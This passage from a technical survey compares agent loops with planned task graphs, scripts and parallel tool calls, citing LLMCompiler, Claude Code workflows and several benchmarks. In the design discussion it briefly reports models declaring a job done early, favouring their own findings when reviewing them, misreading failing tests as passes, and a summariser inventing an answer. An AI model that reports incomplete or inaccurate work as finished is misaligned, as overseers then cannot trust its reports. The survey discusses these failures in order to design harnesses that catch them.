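A conditional edge looks the same in a diagram whether its routing function checks a test result or calls a model to judge the work. If a model in an earlier reviewing node writes "approve" and the edge's code only reads that word, the model has still chosen the branch. To tell whether a model made the choice, a reader has to trace the value the edge reads back to its source.

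When a node contains an agent loop, the graph's guarantees don't cover what happens inside that node. A harness can put a time limit on the whole node, which gives a worst-case duration, but the graph doesn't specify which files the loop will edit. If that node is the only one in the graph, the system is effectively an agent loop.

A checklist that starts with "write a failing test, then fix the bug" is only text in the history. If the model outputs a code edit first, the harness will apply it. Hu agrees that adding a planner to a loop doesn't change the size of the ready set. The order becomes structural only if the harness refuses edits until, for example, a new test has run and failed. In a weaker version, the model ticks off the items and the harness enforces the order of the ticks, but the model still decides whether each item is done.

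A designer can unroll the bounded cycle into a DAG by writing out all three rounds, with an exit to the report after each test. The DAG then contains every step that might run. This is useful only if the bound is small. LangGraph's default limit of 10,007 steps, for example, would let a two-node cycle repeat about 5,000 times.

An ordinary agent loop can also be unrolled, which is a problem for the definition. Yao and colleagues capped ReAct at seven steps on HotpotQA, so one could draw it in advance as up to seven model calls, each followed by a tool call. The drawing would be a complete static graph, but nearly useless, because every tool node would be labeled "run whatever the model asked for". Whether a graph counts as static therefore depends on whether its nodes name specific actions, such as "run the test suite", or only placeholders, such as "take the next step".

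### The outage that nobody can plan for

Hu concedes that some tasks defeat a static graph, and gives the example "Investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A static graph must contain every step and every arrow before the first step runs.
2. Which repair steps are needed depends on the cause of the outage.
3. Nobody knows the cause until part of the investigation has run.
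4. The possible causes are too varied for anyone to write a branch for each.
5. A catch-all step such as "fix it" doesn't count as a plan for the repair.
6. So nobody can write a static graph for this task in advance.

Hu's explanation is that the fix depends on the diagnosis and the diagnosis on the investigation. This covers premises 2 and 3, but those aren't enough, because the patches in Hu's own bug-fix graph also depend on an analysis that hasn't happened yet, and Hu considers that graph plannable. The argument therefore depends on premises 4 and 5.

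Premise 4 holds for only some outages. A team whose outages nearly always come from a bad release, a full disk or an expired certificate can write a branch for each cause, plus a fourth that calls an engineer. This may be why Hu elsewhere lists incident response among the tasks that a planner can lay out before execution. Hu has no data on how many outages fall outside the known branches.

As for premise 5, "investigate, diagnose, fix, verify" is a valid DAG that fits any outage, and it has some value because it stops the agent from skipping verification. But someone asked to approve the plan would want to know which systems the fix will touch, and the graph doesn't show this. The objection therefore succeeds against graphs detailed enough to review, for outages whose causes nobody foresaw.

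Yue and colleagues reach a similar view from the literature. They find that a system needs to edit its graph during execution when partial results reveal something that couldn't have been known when a one-shot plan was made. They present this as a pattern across papers, not a law, and say the field has no clear theory of when dynamic structure is necessary.

### Replanning, and when it turns back into a loop

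One reply to the objection is to plan only the steps that can be known in advance. For the outage, version 1 of the plan could list three parallel steps (reading the logs, listing recent releases and checking disk space), followed by a diagnosis. If the cause is a bad release, a planner writes version 2, which contains the steps for rolling the release back, testing the service and notifying the users. In Hu's design, the nodes and edges of a version never change, so any change in structure requires a new version. Each action in the trace therefore belongs to a known plan, and an operator could read version 2 before anything is rolled back.

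However, Hu's rules for replanning don't fit this case well. They let the system replan only after it has retried a failed node and then adjusted that node's configuration. In the outage, no node has failed, and a new plan is needed because the diagnosis succeeded. A harness would need a scheduled planning point, such as a final node in version 1 that requests version 2. The fixed order is also wasteful when the plan itself is wrong. If a step fails because the planner omitted an arrow, the system still has to retry and adjust the step before it may correct the graph.

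A cautious planner could write a one-step plan, look at the result, and then write a new version of the plan, again with one step. This process is an agent loop in which each step is recorded as a new plan version. The ready set never holds more than one node, nothing is known about the next step until the model writes it, and the list of versions adds little to the trace.

A system can fall anywhere between this and a single complete plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) calls the number of steps an agent plans before execution the planning horizon, and treats planning strategies as differing only in when they call the model. The average number of steps a system runs per planning call roughly measures where it falls in this range. The outage run has four steps in version 1 and three in version 2, so it averages 3.5, while an agent loop that requests one call at a time averages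 1. No particular number marks the border, but as the average approaches 1, there is less to inspect in advance or run in parallel.

What triggers a new plan also matters. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), code computes a staleness score from the time elapsed and from changes in the agent's position, nearby objects and hazards, and triggers replanning when the score reaches a threshold. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) includes prompts for planning at a fixed interval of K steps. Under either rule, an operator can say beforehand what will cause the plan to change. If a model instead reviews the plan after every step and may rewrite it, the model has as much freedom as in an agent loop, even if it almost never makes a change, and long plans make the run look more predictable than it is.

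There are practical reasons to replan less often. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), which deals with agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, describes how the planner's prompt grows with each observation and failure, which makes replanning slower and its duration more variable. It proposes a controller that decides at each possible replanning point whether to call the planner and, if so, how many tokens and how much time to allow it.

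The evidence for long plans is mixed. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* compared complete plans, revised only on demand, with planning one step at a time. On well-defined data tasks, the complete plans were as accurate and used fewer tokens, by a factor of two to three according to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026). In *PilotRL* (2025), by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model did best on BabyAI, a set of tasks in a simulated grid world, when it updated its plan at every step. Updating every five steps lowered the success rate by about 15 percent and lengthened the average run to 24.5 steps, compared with 18.2 when the model updated every two steps and fewer still when it updated at every step.

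The *PilotRL* comparison somewhat favours updating the plan at every step, because the model was trained that way. Still, both findings make sense if the better approach depends on how often a step's result changes which steps are needed. A well-defined data query rarely produces such a change, while an agent exploring a grid may encounter one whenever it opens a door.

A planner that replans often can also keep returning to earlier plans, much as ReAct repeated the same thoughts and actions in its failed runs. Hu proves that execution terminates for a given graph, but the proof doesn't limit how many successive versions a planner may produce. Yue and colleagues recommend capping the number of edits and checking for states the run has already been in. A cap on plan versions would serve the same purpose as ReAct's cap on steps.

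## Task graphs and scripts that a model writes before acting

A model that plans several steps ahead has to write its plan in a form that ordinary code can run. It can list the tasks and mark which results each one needs, or it can write a program. Either way, the model chooses the structure, and code enforces it once the run starts.

### LLMCompiler: a task list with placeholders

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMCompiler, an early system for running task lists, tested in late 2023. A planner, which is a model call, writes the list. A task fetching unit, a simple queue with no model in it, releases each task when its inputs are available. An executor then runs the released tasks, several at a time if possible.

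One of their examples asks how much Microsoft's market capitalization would have to grow to exceed Apple's. The planner receives the question, descriptions of the tools and perhaps some sample plans, and writes something like this:

```
$1 = search("Microsoft market cap")
$2 = search("Apple market cap")
$3 = math("$2 / $1")
$4 = finish()
```

The planner writes the third line before either value has been looked up, so the line refers to the two results by number, using the placeholders `$1` and `$2`. The searches contain no placeholders, so the fetching unit releases both at once. When their results arrive, it replaces the placeholders with them and releases the division. If Apple were worth $3.0 trillion and Microsoft $2.4 trillion, the division would give 1.25, so Microsoft would have to grow by more than 25 percent. The last line calls a model, which reads the results and either answers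 the user or asks for another plan.

ReAct would need four model calls for this question, each with a longer history than the one before. LLMCompiler needs two, one to plan and one to answer, plus any that the tools make. (The math tool in the experiments used a model to turn each request into a formula.)

The planner's instructions require increasing task numbers and allow a task to use only the results of earlier tasks. A plan that follows these rules can't contain a cycle, because every arrow in the graph runs from a lower number to a higher one. The rules also allow streaming, in which the executor starts a task while the planner is still writing the rest, because no later line can add a dependency to an earlier task. On ParallelQA, a benchmark that combines Wikipedia searches with arithmetic, streaming cut the average time from 21.7 to 16.7 seconds. It saved 3 percent or less on two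 benchmarks where the searches were too quick to overlap much with the planning.

The system replans when no single plan can cover a task. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each plan covers one round, in which models propose and rate partial solutions and a tool keeps the best. If none reaches 24, the planner writes a new plan from the ones kept. With GPT-4 this took 84 seconds on average, versus 241 for a sequential search by the same method, with nearly equal success rates. ReWOO, another system from 2023, also planned before acting in order to save tokens, but according to Kim and colleagues it lacked parallel calls and replanning.

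### Where the savings came from

The main comparison was with ReAct, using the same model and tools:

| Benchmark and model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Seconds | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | ReAct | 62.5 | 7.1 | $5.00 |
| | LLMCompiler | 62.0 | 4.0 | $1.47 |
| Movie Recommendation, GPT-3.5 Turbo | ReAct | 72.5 | 20.5 | $20.46 |
| | LLMCompiler | 77.1 | 5.5 | $3.04 |
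| ParallelQA, GPT-4 Turbo | ReAct | 89.1 | 35.9 | $480 |
| | LLMCompiler | 89.4 | 16.7 | $103 |

The best-known figures, 3.7 times lower latency and 6.7 times lower cost, come from Movie Recommendation, where each question requires eight independent searches and so suits parallel execution unusually well. The largest gain in accuracy, about 9 percentage points, came on ParallelQA, where LLaMA-2 70B, an open model, rose from 59.6 to 68.1 percent.

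In LLMCompiler's average Movie Recommendation run, planning took 1.88 seconds and writing the answer took 1.62. Even with instant searches, the run would have taken 3.5 seconds, making it at most about six times as fast as ReAct. With GPT-4 on WebShop, a simulated online store, LLMCompiler took 26.7 seconds and ReAct took 19.9. But LLMCompiler bought the right item in 56 percent of tasks, compared with 35 percent for ReAct, partly because it opened all the items its search found, while ReAct tended to settle on one too soon.

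Stopping too soon also explains much of the accuracy gap on Movie Recommendation. ReAct answered before finishing all eight searches in about 85 percent of the questions, whereas LLMCompiler finished them in 99 percent. Adding instructions not to stop early or repeat calls raised ReAct's accuracy from 68.6 percent to the 72.5 percent in the table, still below LLMCompiler's. But a fixed plan also rules out useful extra steps. In under 3 percent of HotpotQA questions, ReAct made a third search under another name after one had failed, and on those questions it was more accurate than LLMCompiler.

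When no task depends on another, a model can get most of the speedup without writing a graph. On Movie Recommendation, OpenAI's parallel tool calls, then a new feature, took 7.4 seconds and scored 77.0 percent.

### Scripts in Claude Code

A program can have loops and branches, which LLMCompiler's task lists lack. In late May 2026 Anthropic added dynamic workflows to Claude Code, its coding agent. In these workflows, the model writes a JavaScript program for the task, and a runtime executes it in the background.

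The script runs subagents, which are agent loops with their own context windows. According to Anthropic's documentation, `agent()` starts one subagent, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs a set of them at the same time and waits for them all to finish. Their results stay in the script's variables, so only the final answer enters the main model's context.

A script for the bug fix might look like this, in simplified notation:

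```
files = agent("List the files involved in the login bug")
notes = parallel(for each file: agent("Read it and report problems", file))
cause = agent("Find the cause", notes)
repeat up to 3 times:
    agent("Write a patch", cause)
    result = agent("Run the tests and report whether they pass")
    if result.passed: stop
```

Unlike Hu's ten-step graph, this script starts one reader for each file the search finds and can request another patch without a new plan version.

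The script contains a loop, so it isn't an acyclic graph, although a designer could make it one by unrolling the three rounds. For work of unknown size, Anthropic also suggests looping until a round finds nothing new. That rule sets no maximum, so the limit comes from the runtime. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which compares agent frameworks, Claude Code allowed 16 subagents at once and 1,000 in total as of July 2026. *GRADE* (2026) also found cycles in 74 of 1,051 workflow graphs generated by AFlow, a program that searches for effective workflows.

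The stopping test in the bug-fix script depends on a model as well as on structure. The script has no direct access to files or the command line, so it can't run the tests and instead reads `result.passed` from a subagent's report. If the subagent misreads a failing run as a pass, the loop stops with a broken patch. A harness that ran the tests and read the exit code would avoid this.

One request can also lead to several workflows in a row, for example one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. Between scripts, the main model chooses what comes next, so the sequence resembles a series of plan versions.

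### Anthropic's reasons for moving the plan into code

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) names three problems that get worse the longer a model works in one context window. The model may stop early and declare the job done, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when asked to check them. And it may drift from the original goal over many turns, especially when compaction drops a detail such as an instruction not to do something. The post doesn't measure how often these problems happen or how much a workflow helps.

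The case for workflows is strongest when the problem is a model stopping too early. A script that loops over 50 items starts 50 subagents, even if a model choosing each step would have stopped sooner. The Movie Recommendation results show the same effect with a fixed list of searches. A subagent can still do a poor job on its item.

For the second problem, a workflow can give the checking to a subagent that didn't produce the finding. This helps only if the script leaves the checker free to disagree, because instructions that point toward an expected answer carry the preference of the model that wrote them into the checker's context. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write JavaScript workflows and screened the training examples for review steps with such instructions.

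Goal drift is the hardest to judge. A subagent with a short, focused task has less history to lose, but it starts with only what the script passes to it. If the user said not to touch the payment code, that instruction has to appear in the prompt of every subagent that might change the code. The instruction can then be lost when the model writes the script, rather than when the harness compacts the history.

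Workflows can also use substantially more tokens than a typical session, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, which suggests starting with a limited task. Its main example is a much larger task, in which hundreds of subagents, with two reviewers for each file, ported the JavaScript runtime Bun to about 750,000 lines of Rust in eleven days. For ordinary coding, Anthropic advises users to ask whether the task needs more compute, since most such tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers.

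### Mistakes in a plan

A plan can be wrong and still pass a check for cycles and unreachable steps, as all the mistakes below would. Hu lists five kinds of planner error: a missing arrow, a needless arrow, the wrong join, steps that are too fine and steps that are too coarse. With the durations used earlier, the bug fix takes 123 seconds when the graph is right.

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| `search_utils` waits for `search_auth` | The run takes 125 seconds |
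| `update_docs` waits for `fix_A` | None, because the documentation still finishes before the tests |
| `run_tests` needs both patches | If one patch step keeps failing, the tests can't start without a new plan |
| `analyze` needs only one of the two files | The analysis may start too soon, and the executor may skip the other file |
| Finding, opening and reading a file are separate steps | More steps to start and more results to pass on |
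| One step does both searches in turn | The run takes 125 seconds, and a failure is harder to trace |

The fourth mistake, a join that is too loose, is the reverse of the join error that Hu discusses. It is worse because the run continues with half its input, whereas a join that is too strict stops the run, so somebody notices.

The notation affects which mistakes are likely. LLMCompiler treats two tasks as independent unless one contains a placeholder for the other's output, so planner oversights tend to leave out dependencies. In a script, each line normally waits for the one before it, so oversights tend to add unnecessary waiting. Placeholders are also poorly suited to dependencies that carry no data. For example, tests must wait until a patch is written to disk, but they might not use any text from the step that wrote it. The plan format in *OrchDAG* (2025) can express such a dependency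 because it gives each task a separate list of dependencies as well as placeholders.

A script can run its steps in the right order and still not give each step the information it needs. The bug-fix script above has this fault. In the second round, the subagent that writes the patch receives `cause` again but not the test results, so it has no information about what went wrong with the first patch and may write much the same one. Passing `result` along with `cause` fixes this.

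### Why output checks can miss a missing arrow

Hu accepts that the design can't detect needless arrows, but claims that it can catch missing ones. If the planner leaves out the arrow from `read_auth` to `analyze`, Hu says, the analysis receives incomplete input and its output fails the step's contract, a statement of what the output must contain. That failure starts the recovery process.

This works when the step can't run without the missing result. A division fails at once without a second number, and so does a file read without a file name. The analysis, however, takes text and returns text. Its contract might require a suspected cause, a file name and a line number. A model that has seen only the helper file can supply all three, and they will pass a format check even if the bug is in the authentication file.

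A distinction later in Hu's paper undermines the claim. The paper separates syntactic validation, which checks things like fields and types, from semantic validation, which checks whether an answer is right. It acknowledges that semantic checks are less reliable, especially when a model performs them. Catching the missing file takes a semantic check, or at least a contract that requires evidence from both files. But writing that contract requires knowing that the analysis needs both files, and a planner with that information would probably have drawn the arrow. If one model call writes both the graph and the contracts, it may well make the same omission in each.

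If the analysis named the wrong cause, the tests would probably reject the resulting patch, but the failure would appear at the test step, and recovery would begin by retrying the tests instead of the analysis. Nothing tests the documentation, so the wrong explanation could stay there.

Timing can also hide the mistake. If steps share a workspace, the analysis has access to any file that has arrived by the time it starts. Both reads take about a second, so the authentication file might arrive in time on most runs and late on a few. A developer could test the plan several times without seeing a problem.

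Even a correct graph can lose inputs. In Claude Code, `agent()` returns an empty value if its subagent hits an error it can't recover from, and the sample script in Anthropic's documentation drops empty values before continuing. A report on 50 files could therefore become a report on 48 and look just as complete. One line of code that compares the number of results with the number of files would catch this, but it wouldn't show whether a model used what it received. *GRADE* points out that a declared workflow graph doesn't establish which earlier result a step actually consumed.

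### How accurately models write plans

Kim and colleagues traced only three of LLMCompiler's 36 failures on ParallelQA to the planner, which had, for example, put the wrong task number in a placeholder. Most failures came from the tools. For example, the math tool sometimes picked the wrong figure from a search result. But ParallelQA has small task graphs and two tools, and the planner's prompt included five worked examples.

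Planning gets much harder with larger graphs and more tools. In *Beyond ReAct*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to turn 500 easy and 500 hard requests into DAGs of tool calls, then compared the results with reference plans. They scored the steps and the arrows separately with F1, which combines the share of a model's choices that appear in the reference with the share of the reference that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

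| Planner | Requests | Steps, F1 | Arrows, F1 | Whole graph identical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.93 | 0.78 | 64 |
| | Hard | 0.86 | 0.46 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 | Easy | 0.95 | 0.82 | 64 |
| | Hard | 0.90 | 0.49 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | Easy | 0.98 | 0.91 | 80 |
| | Hard | 0.90 | 0.66 | 32 |

The models mostly chose the right tools, even for hard requests, but got many of the dependencies wrong. Hu cites a similar result from an earlier benchmark, WorFBench, in which GPT-4 did about 15 percent worse at planning graphs than at planning sequences.

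The scores probably understate how many plans would have worked. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference plans, but when Wei and colleagues tested it as a planner, its graphs matched the references for only 51 percent of the easy requests and 8 percent of the hard ones. Some mismatches must be errors, but others may be different plans that would also work. The models are also old by now, so the gap between the scores for steps and arrows is more informative than the scores themselves.

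More recently, Li and colleagues tested scripts by giving Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. It got 71.5 percent right when it answered directly and only 65.1 percent when it could choose to write a workflow. After training on examples of good workflows, it got 87.9 percent right with the same choice. The subagents weren't trained, so the gain didn't come from improvements in them. Better scripts can't explain the whole gain either, because the trained model also improved to 77.2 percent when answering directly, and the workflows had web search while direct answers didn't.

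The training examples came from a stronger model, GLM-5.3, and all of them had led to correct answers. But after another model screened them for defects, only 712 of 2,257 made it into the final stage of training. The defects included leading instructions to checkers, guesses that a script presented as facts, and information that never reached the subagent that needed it. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the plan behind it was sound.

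*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) measured lost information on a larger scale. It gave models a task graph with all the dependencies already drawn and asked them to assign the tasks to agents and declare which results to send from one agent to another. GPT-5.5 omitted an average of 0.75 required transfers per plan with 20 tasks and 6.3 with 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted almost none at either size and still declared every transfer at 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 declared 98 percent of them at 500 tasks but only 44 percent at 1,000. A single missing rule may explain such a sudden drop, because the models write general rules that an interpreter expands into individual transfers.

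Most of these measurements come from a simulator that halves the value of a result when its transfer is missing, so the measured loss partly depends on that setting. But in real runs on 20 tasks, the average score also rose, from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5, when Ren and colleagues added at most one missing transfer to each plan, chosen with the simulator's help.

A harness could prevent this kind of mistake. If the graph already shows which task needs which result, ordinary code can deliver each result without a model requesting it. When the simulator did this for plans with 100 tasks, the quality gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and a much weaker planner, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, shrank from 0.247 to 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

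Code can't as easily work out which files a subagent will need, and models tend to grant access to too many. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as managers of subagent teams, with a workflow tool available. The best, Claude Fable 5, completed 74 percent of the tasks. For every model, subagents opened on average fewer than half of the files they had permission to use. Some spare access is reasonable, since a manager can't always tell in advance which file holds the answer, but it also lets a faulty subagent do more damage.

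## Parallel tool calls chosen by the model

A model can start several steps at once, without writing a graph or a script, by putting several tool calls in one reply. The harness may run these calls at the same time. On LLMCompiler's film questions, parallel tool calling alone gave most of the speedup.

### One reply, several calls

The six-line agent loop needs a change to one line:

```
history = history + run_all(reply.tool_calls)
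```

For the river question, the model's first reply can now request both searches. The harness runs them and returns both results together, and the model then answers. The run takes two model calls instead of three, and the harness sends the Danube article once instead of twice.

According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the calls in one reply have no order, so the harness may run them all at once or in any sequence. But all the results must go back in a single message, so the model can't continue until the slowest call has finished. If the authentication search takes two seconds and the helper search takes ten, the loop waits ten seconds before it reads either file. A graph executor could start reading the authentication file after two seconds.

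In parallel tool calls, only the tools run at the same time. The model still writes its reply one token at a time, so if two calls each contain a patch, it writes one patch after the other. In the bug fix, batching the searches saves two seconds and batching the reads saves one, plus the time for two model calls. For both patches to be written at once, the calls would have to start subagents to write them.

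By Hu's way of counting, a reply with five calls gives the harness a ready set of five. But the reply doesn't specify dependencies between the calls, so the harness relies on the model's implicit judgment that there are none. Anthropic says Claude occasionally gets this wrong, for example by creating a resource and updating it in the same reply. It advises developers to run every call, return the error from any that lacked a prerequisite, and let Claude issue that call again.

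An interface can also let a call use the result of an earlier call in the same reply. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the model refers to that result with a placeholder such as `$1.events[0].id`, and the executor runs the calls level by level. Such a reply is a small task graph, much like an LLMCompiler plan.

### A switch for fewer calls, prompts for more

Anthropic and OpenAI allow parallel tool calls by default, but developers can turn them off. Anthropic's setting, `disable_parallel_tool_use`, limits a reply to one call. OpenAI's is `parallel_tool_calls: false`. In LangChain's example of the OpenAI setting, a model is asked to call an addition tool twice, and its reply contains only one call.

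This limits the number of calls, but not what each call does. One shell command can delete ten files, and a tool can accept a list of other calls to run. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) shows how to build such a tool for models that tend to make one call at a time. In the recorded run, Claude made two ordinary parallel calls instead of using the batch tool. The sample code runs the listed calls one after another, so the batch tool reduces the number of model calls but not the time spent running tools.

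Anthropic mainly suggests using prompts to get more parallel calls, such as an instruction to invoke all relevant tools at once when operations are independent. Claude also batches fewer calls when the conversation history shows each result returned in a separate message. Developers can check for batching by dividing the number of tool calls by the number of replies that contain any. An average above 1 means the model is batching at least some of the time.

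A prompt makes batching more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The model may read four files in one reply and the next four one at a time. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to write code that handles several calls per reply, although a reply may contain one or none. In the river graph, by contrast, both lookups enter the ready set together on every run.

A model may also leave out some calls in a very large batch. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) includes tests with 60 to 100 independent calls, designed to find the point at which Anthropic's models start to do this. It checks separately whether the model made every call and whether its answer was right, because a model can sometimes answer from its training without making all the calls.

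### Effects that land out of order

Running a batch of tool calls in parallel is usually harmless when the calls only read. When they change something, the order can matter. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (June 2026) tested ToolNode, LangGraph's widely used standard component for running the tool calls in a reply, and found that it doesn't preserve this order. ToolNode starts all the calls together and returns their results in the order the model listed them, but each call takes effect whenever it finishes.

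Khan gave three models a task with five tools, which create a database, update its structure, load reference data, build a search index and switch on live traffic. The prompt didn't ask for parallel calls. Khan treated the order in which a model listed its calls as the intended order, and counted a reordering whenever the calls took effect in a different order.

| Model | Turns tested | Turns with several calls | Turns with reordered effects |
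|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o mini issued all five calls at once in 18 turns, and they took effect out of order every time. With two calls, 4 of 12 turns were out of order. The calls always took effect in order from the fastest tool to the slowest, and when Khan gave every tool the same delay, the reorderings disappeared. In some runs the harness sent live traffic to a database that it hadn't created yet. A developer reading the history wouldn't have noticed, because the results appeared in the right order in all 33 turns with several calls.

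Khan then replaced ToolNode's default behaviour with a sequencer, which starts each call only after the previous one has finished. Reorderings fell from 24 to 0 in the same 33 turns, as the sequencer guarantees. The more useful finding is that released software reorders effects when it runs batches that real models wrote. The tools and their delays were simulated, so 24 out of 33 isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at keeping dependent calls out of the same batch.

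The study doesn't measure how much time the sequencer adds to these batches, but five calls lasting 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds would take 15 seconds in sequence instead of 5 in parallel. Using the sequencer for every batch would also slow down harmless reads.

Anthropic advises against sequential execution because it adds latency and hides the underlying mistake. It recommends returning the error and letting the model try again, but there is no error to return if the tool that switches on traffic succeeds without a database. A harness could instead run reads in parallel and writes in the listed order, provided it knows which calls are writes. The tools in *Small agents should know what their tools do* declare this.

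Even with a sequencer, the model writes all five calls before it sees any results. If creating the database fails, a simple sequencer still tries to load data into it, so the harness should cancel the remaining calls after a failure. Turning parallel calls off is safer because the model sees each result before choosing the next step, but this takes four more model calls.

### Prompting for a set number of calls

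If batching depends on the prompt, a developer can try asking for a specific number of calls. Lin, Liew and colleagues did this in *W&D* (February 2026) with research agents that search the web. Before each model call, their harness inserted a message requiring m or m + 1 tool calls if the model made any, and the models followed it closely.

The main tests used GPT-5 and 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. With up to 100 turns available, asking for three calls per turn instead of one had these effects:

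| | One call per turn | Three calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 66 | 68 |
| Average turns | 45.7 | 23.8 |
| Seconds per question | 1,523 | 904 |
| Cost of 100 questions | $102.50 | $65.70 |

The agent with three calls per turn made more tool calls per question, roughly 70 compared with 45, but it was cheaper and faster because it needed about half as many model calls.

The effect of parallel calls on accuracy depended on the turn limit. With ten turns, accuracy rose from 44 percent with one call per turn to 56 percent with eight, which is unsurprising because the agent could make eight times as many searches. With 100 turns, accuracy was 68 percent with two or three calls per turn and 63 percent with eight.

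Lin and colleagues also read some of the runs to see why extra calls helped. In one, a tool failed to read a PDF about university tuition, and the model that summarised the page made up an answer. The agent making one call per turn accepted it, but the agent making parallel calls had sent several similar requests and got conflicting answers, so it searched again and found the right figure. The redundant calls helped here, and a planner trying to avoid duplicate work might have removed them.

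They then varied the number of calls during a run. Starting with three per turn and reducing it to two after turn 25 and one after turn 50 gave 74 percent accuracy, and the reverse schedule gave 63 percent. Letting the model choose between one and four gave 72 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that models can't yet determine the best number themselves, but the evidence is weak. On 100 questions, the gap between 74 and 72 percent is two questions. Even the gap between the decreasing schedule and a constant three calls, 74 versus 68 percent, is hard to interpret, because the two schedules are identical for the first 25 turns and the average run ended before then.

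The effect on turn count also varied by model. Three calls per turn cut DeepSeek-V3.2's average from 78 turns to 52.5, with almost no change in accuracy. For Qwen3-235B, the average rose from 18.5 turns to 52.1, and accuracy rose from 8 to 11 percent.

### Training a model to act in parallel

A prompt can set the number of calls but can't tell the model which ones to issue together. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to work this out. Their agent alternates between searching for suitable tools and using them. Before using them, it writes a plan that lists the calls and their dependencies. It then issues the calls in layers, each containing only calls whose dependencies are complete.

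The model first learned from example runs and then practised with simulated tools, earning rewards for following the format, getting the right outcome and planning well. To score the plans, the researchers had several models vote on which of 50,011 tools depend on which others. The reward also measured how many of the planned calls the agent carried out, so the plan seems to work like the written checklist described earlier. The model strongly tends to follow it, but the harness doesn't enforce it.

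The agent was tested on ToolBench, a set of 765 tasks that require finding and calling the right tools. The table gives success rates for untrained models, which also searched for tools during each task. A task counts as a success if either of two attempts solves it.

| Model | One call at a time (%) | Parallel calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.0 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 55.5 |

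Parallel calls helped GPT-4.1 slightly but made both Qwen models worse. The trained 4-billion-parameter model reached 59.9 percent. It made about two calls or searches per turn, while no other system averaged more than 1.1. It needed an average of 3.74 turns across ToolBench and a smaller benchmark.

The trained model's lead over GPT-4.1 depends on how the scores are averaged. ToolBench has three groups of tasks, and the study weights them equally even though one has 474 tasks and another has 61. If every task counts equally, the trained model scores 60.4 percent and GPT-4.1 with parallel calls scores 60.0. Matching a much larger model is still impressive. The trained model did better than GPT-4.1 on tasks that needed several tools and worse on those that needed one.

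Fewer turns didn't always mean better batching. When the researchers removed the reward for good plans, the average number of turns fell from 3.76 to 3.52, but success on a single attempt fell from 49.7 to 44.6 percent. They suggest the model was issuing dependent calls before their inputs were ready. A developer who measures only calls per turn could mistake this for an improvement.

### KAIJU's comparison with a graph executor

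Most comparisons between loops and graphs use a loop that makes one call at a time, which makes the graph look better than it would against current agents. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, April 2026) compares its graph executor with a loop that could make parallel calls. It gives a detailed example of a request to check a computer's disk usage, open ports, code repositories and environment variables, and to look up known vulnerabilities in its kernel.

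The loop made five tool calls in its first turn and then spent most of the remaining turns following up on vulnerabilities. It took 9 turns, 14 tool runs and 64.5 seconds. The graph executor took 4 model calls, 10 tool runs and 41.8 seconds.

KAIJU's planner initially produced a graph with only one node, so good planning doesn't explain the difference. Model calls that KAIJU terms reflections reviewed the results after each wave of tool runs and added the missing steps. The graph executor was faster partly because it made four fewer tool runs. The example doesn't show whether the loop's extra research improved its answer.

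Guerin and Guerin also timed 40 queries, ten at each of four levels of difficulty. KAIJU can run a reflection after each wave or after a set number of completed steps, or it can have a model check every result.

| Average seconds | Loop with parallel calls | Graph, review after each wave | Graph, review after a set number of steps | Graph, check on every result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
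| Targeted | 11.3 | 14.9 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Complex | 28.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 | 33.5 |
| Computational | 43.7 | 30.7 | 25.2 | 45.5 |

How often a model reviews the results matters about as much as whether there is a graph. The graph with the fewest reviews was faster than the loop at every level except the simplest, but the graph with a review of every result was slower than the loop at all four levels. The loop used GPT-4.1 throughout, while the graphs used it only for planning and GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, for reviews. Part of the speedup may therefore come from the smaller model, although being able to switch models between steps is an advantage of the graph.

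The loop failed on two of the ten computational queries, while the graphs completed all ten. In one failure, the loop failed to install two software libraries, attempted the calculation without them, and gave an empty answer after 15 turns. Guerin and Guerin blame the growing history. On 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the graph with a review after each wave answered 20 correctly and the loop answered 16.

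### How input tokens add up

The history grows because the harness resends it on every turn. If the instructions and tool descriptions take c tokens and each turn adds k, then n turns send

n·c + k·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. Take ten turns, a base of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens added per turn. The model receives 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 3,000 on the second and 11,000 on the tenth, which adds up to 65,000. Doubling the number of turns to 20 raises the total to 230,000.

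In a graph, each node can receive only its own instructions and the outputs of its predecessors. If E is the number of edges, the total is

n·c + k·E

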